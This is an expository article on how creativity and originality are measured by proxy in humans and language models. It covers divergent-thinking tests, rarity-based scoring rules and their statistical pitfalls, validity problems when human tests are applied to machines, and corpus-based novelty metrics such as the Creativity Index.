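# Measuring creativity and originality in AI systems by proxy

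## Creativity, originality and what a proxy must do

Most researchers define creativity as making things that are both new and worthwhile. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the 1950s, and in the early 2020s computer scientists began giving AI systems the same tests, along with many of their own. No instrument measures creativity directly, so evaluators use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. These include how rare an answer is, how far apart its words are in meaning, how improbable its wording is, how highly judges rate an answer, and how much a batch of answers varies.

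A system can score well on a proxy without having the quality the proxy stands for. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), test-takers name ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. Software looks up an embedding for each word, which is a list of numbers chosen so that words of similar meaning get similar numbers, and the score is the average distance between the embeddings. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, gave the task to five language models and compared their scores with those of 8,572 people. They also scored nouns that a program had drawn at random from WordNet, a large lexical database, and the random nouns scored higher than most people and models. When Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, repeated the exercise with newer models and different embeddings, no model family did better than the random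 draw.

The random draw scored well without being creative, because its words are unrelated and the test scores only the distance between them. People cannot sample evenly from the words they know, so this result leaves open what the test measures in them. But it shows that a high score can have more than one cause, so inferring that a system is more creative because it scored higher requires a further argument. A 2024 paper whose title begins *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative than humans* comes close to making that inference. The rest of the title limits the claim to tests of divergent thinking, a qualification that most readers will give too little weight.

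### Person, process and product

Psychologists mostly use a "standard definition" of creativity, which requires both originality and effectiveness. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave it its usual form in 2012, though the psychologist Morris Stein had published a version in 1953. Some authors write "novelty" for originality, and "usefulness", "value" or "appropriateness" for effectiveness. Novelty is difference from some set of earlier or other items. Appropriateness is fit to the task or context, which can mean that an item makes sense, is useful, is correct or is of good quality. In most tests the novelty score is called "originality", so a column with that heading usually measures only novelty.

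The requirement of appropriateness excludes things that are new but worthless, as a meaningless string of letters may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces this point to Immanuel Kant, who observed that there can be "original nonsense". The random nouns are an example of this.

The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise as a third condition. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable", and she distinguishes three kinds of surprise. An idea may simply be unlikely, like an outsider winning the Derby. It may turn out to fit a familiar style of thinking in a place where nobody had looked. Or it may have seemed impossible until someone had it. Statistics can measure unlikelihood, but it is much harder to see how they could measure the other two kinds, which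 depend on the styles of thinking that people bring with them. Simonton, in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, also argues for three criteria, on the ground that "novelty" combines originality and surprise.

People call persons, processes and products "creative", and definitions differ in which of these they describe. The standard definition describes products, and a person or process is then creative to the extent that it produces creative things. Boden's sentence describes a person's ability, which is recognised by its products, though much of her work concerns the mental processes behind them. Other philosophers include the process in the definition. Maria Kronfeldner requires that the maker did not copy. Berys Gaut requires an agent, since a snowflake can be new and beautiful without being creative.

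A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, assesses only finished text. The same text earns the same score whether the system copied it, produced it by chance or worked it out. This matters for language models because changing one setting can make their output more unusual without necessarily making it better. A language model is a program that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to each possible next token. The setting, called sampling temperature, controls how often the model departs from the likeliest token. Near zero it almost never does, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. Chen and Ding point out that creative and nonsensical continuations are both infrequent in a model's predictions, and sampling cannot distinguish between them.

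Whether a language model counts as creative can depend on whether one judges the product alone. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, observe that language models' output is arguably as creative as people's if only the observable text counts, but that the conclusion reverses once the process, the creator and the environment are considered. No benchmark score will settle this dispute, since both sides can accept the same score.

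### New compared with what

Boden also distinguishes two senses of "new". A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is new to the person who has it. An H-creative idea (H for historical) is, as far as anyone knows, new in human history. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had already used the image, but the girl's remark is still imaginative. She would deserve less credit if an adult had been talking around the topic with her and feeding her pieces of the image. Applying the same condition to a language model requires knowing what its training text contained, and outside evaluators can seldom search that text.

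How original a sentence seems depends on what it is compared with. A four-year-old looks out of the car window at night and says, "The moon is following us home." The remark is new to her because she has never heard anyone say it, but it is common on the web because small children often say it and their parents write it down. Software that scored novelty against a corpus (a collection of texts) of a few thousand recipes would rate the sentence highly original, simply because recipes seldom mention the moon.

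The reference set is the people, texts, outputs or earlier works against which someone judges novelty. The child's sentence stayed the same while the reference set changed, so a novelty score means little unless the reader knows which set was used. Small sets err toward overstating novelty, because enlarging a set can add matches but not remove them. Appropriateness is relative too. Stein's 1953 wording tied the value of a creative work to its acceptance by some group at some point in time, and a different group may not accept it.

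### From a concept to a score

Operationalisation means turning an abstract concept into a task and a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly. In the DAT, the phenomenon is divergent thinking (producing many different answers to an open question), the task is to list nouns, and the metric is the semantic distance between them.

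That account omits a step that evaluators of AI also tend to skip. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish the background concept, the loose everyday idea, from the systematized concept, an explicit statement of what the researcher will take it to mean. The instrument and the measurements come after both. They argue that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. This visibly weakens measurements of creativity. Anyone who had first defined it as "novel relative to this set, and appropriate to that purpose" would have noticed that a list of ten unrelated nouns has no purpose to be appropriate to.

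Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target. Consistent scores alone are not evidence of this, since a tape measure gives consistent readings of a person's height but doesn't measure creativity.

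Researchers usually express the evidence as a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A coefficient of 0 means there is no linear relation.

One kind of evidence is convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same thing. In people, DAT scores correlate at about .32 to .51 with scores on the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), which asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a brick. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) collects these figures from earlier studies. The correlations show that the two tests share something, but this may only be divergent thinking, which both are designed to test.

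A test should also be independent of things it is not meant to measure, which psychologists call discriminant validity. The most obvious of these is general ability. Among people, divergent-thinking scores correlate with intelligence at up to .37. The problem is worse among language models, because strong models tend to do well at most things. One word-association test correlates at about .74 with a ranking of models by creative writing, but it also correlates at about .66 with general capability. Schapiro and colleagues therefore report two figures for each test. They use "validity" for the plain correlation with a creative benchmark, and "specificity" for the correlation that remains after they remove the part of the benchmark scores that general capability predicts.

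Controlling for general capability can remove most of a test's correlation with creative writing. Let a be the correlation between the test and creative writing, b the correlation between the test and general capability, and c the correlation between creative writing and general capability. The correlation left after removing general capability from the creative writing scores is (a − bc) / √(1 − c²). With invented but realistic values of .70 for a, .70 for b and .85 for c, it is about .20. In that case, a test that looked like a good predictor of creative writing would mostly be an indirect measure of general capability.

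The most important evidence is whether high scorers go on to make creative things. For people, this evidence is weak. According to the meta-analyses that Schapiro and colleagues cite, AUT scores correlate with self-reported creative achievement at only .17 to .22, and another study found almost no correlation. Even a correlation of .22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. If the DAT correlates moderately with the AUT, and the AUT weakly with achievement, the correlation between the DAT and achievement could still be zero or negative. Tutone and colleagues call the link between divergent thinking and creativity unproven for both people and AI. Nakajima and colleagues are more positive about the human evidence, citing studies that link semantic-distance measures to creative behaviour in real life.

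### Why validity in people does not carry over to machines

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that test makers validate an instrument on a sample that represents the people it is for. No language model was in the sample. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes two ways this can invalidate a score. First, the population may differ, so the statistical link between answers and trait, estimated from human adults, may not hold for a program. Second, the construct may differ, because a human trait is abstracted from the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives.

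Psychologists use the digit span test, in which a person repeats back a string of digits, in assessing intelligence. The test is informative because working memory limits what people can do. Schapiro and colleagues note that working memory does not limit machines in the same way, so a perfect digit span would reveal little about a machine's intelligence.

Questionnaires provide the clearest data on how proxies fail. Many include reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates the opposite of the trait. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a comparison in which people's scores on the forward and reverse items correlated at −.69 to −.82, as they should. In language models the correlations were +.61 to +.81, meaning that models that agreed more with the statements also agreed more with their opposites. Response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance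 in the human answers and 81–90% in the models'. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in three models given a standard personality questionnaire. Their answers did not show the five-trait structure found in human data, even where the usual index of internal consistency was good.

However, these are self-reports, while a creativity test such as the DAT requires a performance, so agreeing with everything does not raise the score. The questionnaire results are a warning that a well-tested instrument may not work in a new population, but they do not by themselves discredit any particular creativity test.

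Chen and Ding also argued for applying the DAT to language models. They reasoned that it works in people because people find words by moving through a network of associations, and that a model trained on human text should have a similar network. To check, they asked models for ten nouns with no further instruction, ten random nouns, and ten unrelated nouns. The words were more closely related without further instruction than under the other two requests. This shows that the models respond to the task, but not that the scores separate more creative models from less creative ones. Chen and Ding caution that similar semantic networks do not imply equal creativity.

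A system may also get a high score by a method that no person would use. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple greedy algorithm, which builds its list by taking the best available word at each step according to the embedding distances. It scored 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Since language models can learn algorithm-like routines in training, it is possible, though not established, that one of them could reach its score in a way closer to that program than to human association.

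The 2026 study *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* calls the DAT "a validated measure" and had 35 models take it 700 times each, to roughly match the number of human participants. But 700 runs of one model are closer to one individual answering repeatedly than to 700 different people, so the spread of scores means something different for models than for humans.

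The solution is to validate the tests again. Schapiro and colleagues consider a test a valid measure of creativity when its scores correlate strongly with creative achievement within the same population. For machines, this means correlation across many models and on real creative tasks.

### Whether creativity is too vague to measure

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that better validation would not help, because creativity is too vague or too contested to measure. The objection has some force. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* finds two ambiguities in a definition it describes as relatively consensual. Some philosophers reject the value condition outright. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims too quickly to torture them and so is good for nothing. Tutone and colleagues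 stress that judgements of creativity depend on the observer's knowledge, skills and preferences. If experts cannot agree on what creativity is, scoring it to one decimal place seems falsely precise.

Social scientists have measured abstract and often contested concepts, such as democracy and ideology, for over fifty years, as the 2025 version of the paper by Wallach and colleagues points out. They stated which version of the concept they meant and measured that without waiting for agreement, leaving others to dispute the choice. Applied to creativity, this approach yields a partial measure with a label that says what it covers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming a model's score after the behaviour measured, and using the human term only where someone has shown that the measurement is equivalent in humans and models.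 A DAT score would then be called something like "distance between nouns", which would remove much of the dispute over it.

Such a score can still serve as a warning. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of the lists that GPT-4-turbo produced for the DAT. That is useful to know for anyone who wants varied suggestions from the model, however creativity is defined. Novelty is the one condition for creativity that hardly anyone disputes, so low novelty against the right reference set counts against a claim of creativity, though high novelty doesn't establish that the output has value.

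A proxy used for ranking has to do more. Its score has to track the declared quality across all the systems being compared, and keep tracking it once developers know about the score. There is reason to doubt that it will, because a measure tends to stop tracking its target when people optimise it (Goodhart's law).

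## Originality as rarity among other people's answers

An answer that almost nobody else gives is original in at least one sense, and psychologists began scoring originality this way in the early 1950s. The method has an explicit reference set, the other people who took the test. Scoring also seems to require only counting, without judging whether an answer is good, so the method appealed to researchers who wanted an objective score.

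### From Guilford to Torrance

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford wanted to know which abilities make up creative thinking. Wilson, Guilford and Christensen gave 53 tests to 410 air cadets and student officers, then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces the correlations among many scores to a smaller number of underlying dimensions. Nine were already known, including ideational fluency, the ability to produce many ideas. Five were new, and the researchers named one of them originality.

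In a 1953 paper, the same three researchers used three indicators of originality: uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness (Forthmann, Paek and colleagues, 2020, *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*). Barron (1957) describes the scoring of Guilford's tests. When people proposed unusual uses for objects, the score depended on how infrequent those uses were in the sample. In the Consequences test, people wrote down what would happen if certain changes suddenly took place, and the score depended on how clever or remote the consequences were. In Plot Titles, people suggested titles for two story plots, and the score was the number of titles that were clever rather than obvious.

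Only uncommonness can be measured by counting. Researchers have since automated rough measures of the other two, using embeddings for remoteness and language models as judges for cleverness. All of these scores are still called "originality", which causes problems later.

Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan used the strictest form of counting in their 1965 study of 151 children. A child got one point for each answer that no other child gave, and none for the rest.

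E. Paul Torrance's tests, first called the Minnesota Tests of Creative Thinking, became the most widely used creativity tests. He adapted Guilford's brick question for schoolchildren by replacing the brick with tin cans and books, which he thought children were more likely to have handled. His tests produced four scores: fluency (the number of relevant ideas), flexibility (the number of categories they fall into), originality (their statistical rarity), and elaboration (the amount of detail). Scorers judge rarity using the manual's list of common answers, which earn no originality credit. They therefore don't need a fresh sample, but they are comparing each answer with those of people Torrance's team tested years earlier.

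The four scores are not fully independent of Guilford's work, although they were published separately. *Problems in the Assessment of Creativity* points out that all four appear in his "structure of intellect", and that each creativity test reflects its developer's beliefs about what creativity is. Agreement between a Torrance test and a Guilford test is therefore weak evidence that either measures creativity.

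### Three scoring rules applied to one brick

Suppose N people take the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) and k of them give a certain answer. The answer's share is k/N. The common scoring rules use this share differently:

- A frequency weight gives the answer 1 − k/N. In an example from Forthmann and colleagues, two people out of five propose using a knife as a screwdriver, so the answer earns 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.
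- A 5% cut-off gives one point if k/N is below 0.05, and otherwise nothing.
- Strict uniqueness gives one point if k = 1, and otherwise nothing.

Arthur Cropley's 1967 version of the cut-off gives an answer zero points if its share is 15% or more, one point if it is below 15%, two below 5%, three below 3% and four below 1%.

The choice of scoring rule can change who ranks as most original. In a hypothetical example, 100 people name uses for a brick, and three of them give three answers each.

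| Respondent | Answers, with the share of people giving each | Average frequency weight | Answers under 5% | Unique answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | bookend (8%), step to reach a shelf (7%), plant stand (6%) | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | doorstop (40%), flower press (4%), ground up for pigment (3%) | 0.84 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | doorstop (40%), weapon (30%), pretend telephone (1%) | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |

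Ana ranks first under the frequency weight, Ben under the 5% cut-off and Chloe under strict uniqueness. Ana falls to last under the cut-off because all her answers are fairly uncommon but none is rare enough to count. Researchers can't tell from the data which ranking is right. A researcher who picks uniqueness has decided that one answer nobody else gave is worth more than three that few others gave.

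The value of k also depends on judgement, because someone must first decide which answers count as the same. Forthmann and colleagues merged answers that differed only in functionally irrelevant ways, such as drinking milk and drinking juice as uses for a cup. Splitting them would have produced more unique answers. One person did all the sorting in their study. They say this is common, but recommend using at least two people.

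### Longer lists collect more points

When a test gives one point for each rare answer, people can raise their originality score by giving more answers. If one in ten of a person's answers is rare, ten answers earn one point on average and thirty earn three, even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed. Psychologists call this the fluency confound.

Adding up frequency weights makes it worse, since even a common answer earns most of a point. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, the supplement to a review by Reiter-Palmon, Forthmann and Barbot, scores one invented list of uses for a cardboard box under many different rules. The list has 11 valid answers, with weights from 0.685 (a shelter for cavies, which 31.5% of people gave) to 0.993. The weights add up to 9.96, so the total mostly reflects the number of answers. In the brick example, someone who wrote ten uses, each of which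 30% of people also wrote, would score 7.0, compared with Ana's 2.79. An earlier study called this kind of total "weighted fluency".

Dennis Hocevar reported in 1979 that originality scores had little reliability once he controlled statistically for fluency. Silvia, Winterstein and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing creativity with divergent thinking tasks*, again criticised giving points for infrequent answers and adding them up. Benedek, Mühlmann and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of Divergent Thinking by means of the Subjective Top-Scoring Method*, list low reliability and a lack of convergent and discriminant validity among the persistent problems of traditional originality scores.

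However, fluency may itself contribute to originality. People usually write down the obvious uses first and stranger ones later, so someone who keeps going may find ideas that a person who stops early never would. If so, part of the correlation between fluency and originality is real, and removing all of it overcorrects. But a summed score can't distinguish a person who had better ideas from one who simply had more, even though researchers usually report it as if it could.

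### Rarity depends on how many people took the test

If 1% of all people would think of a certain use, and one of them takes the test with 99 others, the probability that none of the others gives the same answer is 0.99^99, or about 0.37. With 999 others, the probability is 0.99^999, or about 0.00004. The same person giving the same answer is therefore far less likely to earn a point for uniqueness in the larger sample.

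This happens because the cut-off for strict uniqueness falls as the sample grows. An answer must have a share below 2/N to earn the point, which means below 2% among 100 people and below 0.2% among 1,000. A fixed cut-off avoids that problem but has others in small samples. For instance, Cropley's top mark requires a share below 1%, so nobody in a sample of 100 can earn that mark, because the smallest possible share is exactly 1%.

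Even with a fixed cut-off, an answer's share in a sample is only an estimate of its share in the population. According to the supplement to the scoring review, if 2% of people would give an answer, a researcher must test 259 people to have an 80% chance of showing, with a standard significance test, that its share is under 5%. That figure is for a single answer, and a typical study has hundreds of answers.

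Forthmann and colleagues measured how imprecise these estimates are, using the answers of 202 people who had two and a half minutes each to name uses for a paperclip, a garbage bag and a rope. After merging, there were 900 different answers, of which 379 (about 42%) came from only one person each and so would count as unique.

They fitted a model in which the probability that a person gives an answer is

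P = exp(b + h) / (1 + exp(b + h)),

where b is how readily people in general come up with the answer and h is how productive this person is. The reliability of the estimates of b is one minus the average squared standard error divided by the variance of b across answers. For the paperclip this is 1 − 0.32/0.95, or about .66. The other two objects came out at .62 and .67. A reliability of 1 would mean no measurement error, and Forthmann and colleagues treat .80 as good.

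They then drew smaller samples from the same data:

| People in the sample | Paperclip | Garbage bag | Rope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | .14 | .03 | .12 |
| 100 | .47 | .39 | .47 |
| 150 | .59 | .54 | .60 |

With 50 people, the frequencies are close to noise. A study would need 300 to 400 people to reach .80, by extrapolation. Wallach and Kogan had 151, and some studies of divergent thinking have used 30 or fewer.

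The averages also hide that estimates were most reliable for common answers and least reliable for unique ones, at about .50 even in the full sample. So scores are least trustworthy for the people ranked as most original. This matters a good deal when a school uses the scores to pick children for a special programme.

These figures describe how precisely a sample estimates an answer's frequency. They don't directly measure the reliability of a person's total score, because errors in separate answers can partly cancel when a scorer combines many of them. Strict uniqueness scoring benefits less from this cancelling because it uses only the answers whose frequencies are least certain.

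### Nonsense and old norms

Rarity scoring doesn't measure whether an answer makes sense. In the cardboard-box list, one suggestion is to feed the box to your car. If scorers counted it, it would probably earn the maximum under every rule, since no one else is likely to have written it. Scorers exclude it as inadequate, so a person has already judged appropriateness before the supposedly objective counting starts.

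A published list of common answers solves the sample-size problem if its makers tested enough people, but it can become outdated. Many people today know that a straightened paperclip will open a phone's SIM tray. A list from 1966 would not include that answer, so a scorer who followed the list would count it as original. A list made in one country may also be wrong for another, because people there may use the same object differently.

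### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for the fluency confound is to average the scores instead of adding them. Someone who writes thirty ordinary uses then gains nothing over someone who writes ten. But averaging lowers a person's score when they add ordinary answers to a rare one. If Chloe had written only "pretend telephone", her average frequency weight would have been 0.99 instead of 0.76, and she would have beaten Ana. Her two ordinary answers didn't make "pretend telephone" less original, and someone looking for ideas could easily ignore them.

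Best-two scoring, which Silvia and colleagues proposed, avoids this problem by scoring the same number of answers for everyone. Test-takers mark the two answers they consider most creative, and raters judge only those, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. Benedek and colleagues studied how the number of chosen ideas and the time allowed affect the method's reliability and validity. The scores depend partly on how well people recognise their own best ideas, which may be a useful skill but differs from the ability to come up with them. The method also requires paying raters.

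Best-two scoring replaces the uniqueness score rather than repairing it. It relies on raters' opinions instead of a count of how rare each answer is, so the reference set becomes whatever the raters happen to have seen or thought of before.

Relevance filters can remove clear nonsense, such as feeding a box to a car, but the scorer must still judge borderline answers. A stricter filter lets less nonsense through but also removes more strange answers that are clever. Borderline answers are often the rarest, so a few of these decisions can change a person's score considerably.

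In a reply to Silvia and colleagues, John Baer argues that scoring systems are not why divergent-thinking tests have disappointed. He had used expert-style ratings, the kind on which best-two scoring is based, to judge a wide range of things people had made, and found little correlation between the ratings across different kinds of work. If creativity is not one general ability, even a perfect measure of unusual brick uses would be little help in judging how creative a person's poems are. The score could still measure how unusual someone's brick uses are, but it would be weaker evidence that the person is creative in general, and it looks no safer as evidence that a model is.

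### Whose answers should a model's answers differ from?

When people are tested, the test-takers usually serve as the reference set too. For a language model, a researcher has to choose whether to compare its answers with people's answers only, with other models' answers, or with a pool of both.

If a model's answers are compared only with people's, the model can give the same rare answer a thousand times and get full credit each time. Within a human sample, an answer stops being rare once many respondents give it. Silicon Canals reports that on the Divergent Association Task, "microscope" appeared in about 70% of GPT-4's lists and "elephant" in roughly 60%, while the most frequent word among people was "car", at 1.4%. A score for rarity among people with a 5% cut-off would count every word in these lists as original, including "microscope" each time it appeared.

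Pooling all the answers causes the opposite problem. Suppose a researcher adds 1,000 samples from one model to the 100 people's answers about the brick. If 40 people said "doorstop" and the model never does, the share of "doorstop" drops from 40% to 3.6% (40 of 1,100), so the most common human answer counts as original under the 5% cut-off. If 600 of the samples contain "pretend telephone", its share rises from 1% to about 55%, and Chloe loses her point because of the model's answers.

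Researchers have to decide how much weight to give a thousand samples from one model, since they aren't equivalent to answers from a thousand people. Treating each model as one respondent is defensible, but it ignores how often the model repeats itself. It seems better to report separately how rare the model's answers are among people's answers and how often its own samples repeat, because pooling all the answers mixes the two measures.

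Fluency also means something different for a model. People stop listing uses when they run out of ideas or time, whereas the prompt roughly determines the length of a model's list. Asking for fifty uses instead of ten will therefore raise any summed score. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, a 2024 comparison of GPT-4 with people, sensibly matched the number of answers, at about seven per object in both groups.

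Another difficulty is that the test may be in a model's training data. Unusual uses for a brick have been a stock example in psychology for seventy years, and many web pages list them. Forthmann and colleagues put their raw data online, including answers about a rope, one of the two objects in the GPT-4 comparison. This doesn't show that GPT-4 had learned those answers, but a model that repeats a use one person in 200 thought of gets the same credit for rarity as that person. Training on lists of common answers could also help a model avoid them.

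Using new objects reduces the risk that a model will copy published answers, because there are fewer to copy. But new objects have no norms, so someone must test several hundred people on each one before the rarity score means much. Most researchers have found it easier to change the scoring.

### The word stays and the measurement changes

In *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues based their benchmark on Torrance's verbal tests. They had GPT-4 write 100 questions for each of seven kinds of task, such as unusual uses and imaginary consequences. Six popular models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and versions of LLaMA-2, answered all 700. The researchers kept Torrance's four criteria and defined original ideas as those that are "rare or unconventional", but they had GPT-4 rate the answers for originality instead of counting how many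 people or models gave each one.

GPT-4 also rated fluency, which in Torrance's tests is simply a count of answers. On the task of naming common problems, GPT-3.5 received 4.98 for fluency, 4.74 for elaboration and 3.87 for originality. Zhao and colleagues concluded that language models fall short mainly in originality and excel in elaboration, but their evidence is that GPT-4 gave lower ratings for originality than for elaboration. They report that GPT-4's ratings were consistent with human ratings, which supports their use as ratings, but neither set measures how rare the answers were among other people's.

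Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 took the standard Torrance test and scored in the top 1% of people for both fluency and originality. That result suggests originality is a strength of language models, while Zhao and colleagues' benchmark suggests it is their main weakness. Both findings may be right, because the studies tested different models. They also scored originality differently, since the standard test compares answers with those of a human norm group, while the benchmark records a judge's impression. GPT-4's two high scores are also what we would expect if giving many answers had raised its originality score.

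Other comparisons measured semantic distance instead of rarity. Semantic distance is one minus the cosine similarity between two embeddings. In the GPT-4 comparison with matched list lengths, GPT-4 scored higher than people on this measure for both fork and rope. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, measured the distance between each object and its proposed use. They also collected ratings from people who did not know that some of the answers came from AI, because they thought distance alone might miss what humans find original or surprising.

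As with the brick, the way scores are combined can change the result. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated their experiment twice, once as closely as possible and once with instructions and a time limit that were fairer to people. AI had the higher average both times, but when the researchers compared each participant's best answer, AI was ahead only under the original procedure. Whether AI beats people at thinking of unusual uses can therefore depend on whether one compares average or best answers, and on the instructions and time people are given.

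### People working with AI and people working together

A 2026 experiment by Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues, described in the preprint *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, shows the same difficulties in a newer setting. The researchers pre-registered the study, recording their plan in advance, and randomly assigned people to work with either another person (68 pairs) or GPT-4o (72 pairs). The partners took turns on the AUT and on writing a short story.

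In *Q&A*, McAuliffe (2026) interviewed Lai and Beaty for Penn State University about the results. Human pairs produced about 10 uses per object and human–AI pairs about 12. The AI's ideas were also longer, at roughly 13 words compared with three for human ideas. The human–AI pairs seemed more original, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the extra words. The preprint calls the "AI advantage" illusory.

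The number of words in an answer affects cosine-based distances regardless of the idea, according to the supplement to the scoring review. This resembles the fluency confound, except that the score rises with the length of each answer rather than the number of answers. Correcting for length requires a judgment, because some of the extra words may add detail that improves the idea. Torrance's tests handle this by scoring elaboration separately.

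The main measure was semantic variability, or how much the ideas differed from one another. With everyone's ideas pooled, those from human–AI pairs were more alike than those from human pairs. Differences between ideas grew over the session in both groups, but more consistently among human pairs.

Some of this follows from the design. GPT-4o was a member of all 72 human–AI pairs, while the human pairs contained 136 different people, so the human–AI pool would be expected to contain more similar ideas. But people's own ideas, with their partners' contributions removed, were also less varied when they had worked with AI. GPT-4o's repetition can't directly produce that, although people may have followed its suggestions and so had similar ideas. Lai suggests that participants may also have been less engaged when their partner was a machine.

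Other studies of the same question have conflicting results. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes an experiment with 202 university students in Germany, where pairs of people were more original than people working with ChatGPT. Trained judges and an automated scorer rated the answers. *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues, 2026) used crowdsourced ratings and found that originality was equivalent with GPT-4 and human partners.

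*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) goes further by including teams with no people. Pairs of AI systems produced more novel ideas than human pairs in all three tasks, and more novel ideas than a single AI. The results for usefulness were less consistent. In the second task, the single AI produced more useful ideas than human pairs, but neither kind of AI pair did. In the third, all the AI conditions did.

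These experiments differ in their models, tasks and participants, so their results may differ without any of them being wrong. They also measure originality or novelty by different methods, and where the scoring is known, it relies on ratings or distances between meanings. Researchers have mostly stopped asking the original question, which was how many other people would have thought of the same use.

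## Originality as wording that is rare in a corpus or improbable to a model

Psychologists give all their test-takers the same question, so they can count how many gave the same answer. A story or poem has no matching answers to count, so evaluators compare its wording with other text. They either search a large corpus for pieces of it or use a language model to estimate how probable each word was. This expands the reference set from a few hundred test-takers to much of the web, and a program can do all the scoring.

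### Looking up one sentence

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. To measure n-gram novelty, a program splits a text into overlapping n-grams and counts those that don't appear in a corpus. For example, it could check the child's remark "The moon is following us home" against an invented corpus of three sentences: "The moon is bright tonight", "A dog is following us" and "He walked home".

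| Length of sequence | Sequences in the remark | Missing from the corpus | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 6 | none | 0% |
| 2 words | 5 | "us home" | 20% |
| 3 words | 4 | "moon is following", "following us home" | 50% |
| 4 words | 3 | all three | 100% |

So the remark is wholly unoriginal or wholly original depending on n. Real corpora contain billions or trillions of words instead of thirteen, but they too include nearly every common pair of words and very few of the possible long sequences. If a sentence in which a parent reports the same remark were added to the corpus, every figure in the last column would drop to zero.

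In research on language models, this kind of lookup began as a test for copying. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used it in 2023 to measure how much models copy from their training data. According to the summary in *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), they found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, tended to copy large chunks of its training text and had trouble staying coherent where its wording was most novel. In 2024, William Merrill and colleagues compared n-grams in machine-written and human-written text. Neither study was about creativity, since a student can write a dull essay without copying anything.

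*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea that rare wording is a sign of original thinking to a 2016 study of student essays by Scott Crossley and colleagues. Crossley's group assumed that more original essays would contain more unique n-grams. In 2024 a different group applied the same assumption to language models and put "creativity" in the name of the resulting score.

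### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, wanted to know how much of a text someone could rebuild from fragments that already exist on the web. Their basic quantity is L-uniqueness. A program finds every sequence of at least L words that the text shares with the corpus, and marks all the words in those sequences. L-uniqueness is the share of words left unmarked:

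uniq(x, L) = (words of text x outside every matching sequence of L or more words) / (all words of x)

In the moon example with L = 3, the corpus contains "the moon is" and "is following us". Together these cover five of the six words and leave only "home", so L-uniqueness is 1/6, or about 0.17, even though half of the three-word sequences are novel. With L = 4, no sequence matches, so L-uniqueness is 1.

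The Creativity Index adds up these values over a range of lengths:

Creativity Index = uniq(x, 5) + uniq(x, 6) + … + uniq(x, 12)

Lu and colleagues chose this range because L-uniqueness was close to zero for most texts at L = 5 and close to one at L = 12. Their score sums L-uniqueness over the range, so its maximum is 8. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* averages over L instead, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The two versions rank texts identically if they use the same range, but the gap between two groups of texts depends heavily on which range the researcher picks.

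L-uniqueness also depends on the corpus used for comparison. The same human-written film plots scored 0.65 at L = 5 against one sample of text and 0.48 against another.

One form of the index accepts only exact matches, while the other also accepts near-verbatim ones. This way, changing a word or two doesn't make a borrowed phrase count as new. To compare two fragments, the program drops words such as "the" and "it", then uses embeddings to pair each remaining word with the word closest in meaning in the other fragment. It averages the distances between the words in each pair, then repeats the calculation in the other direction. The fragments match if the larger average is below a threshold.

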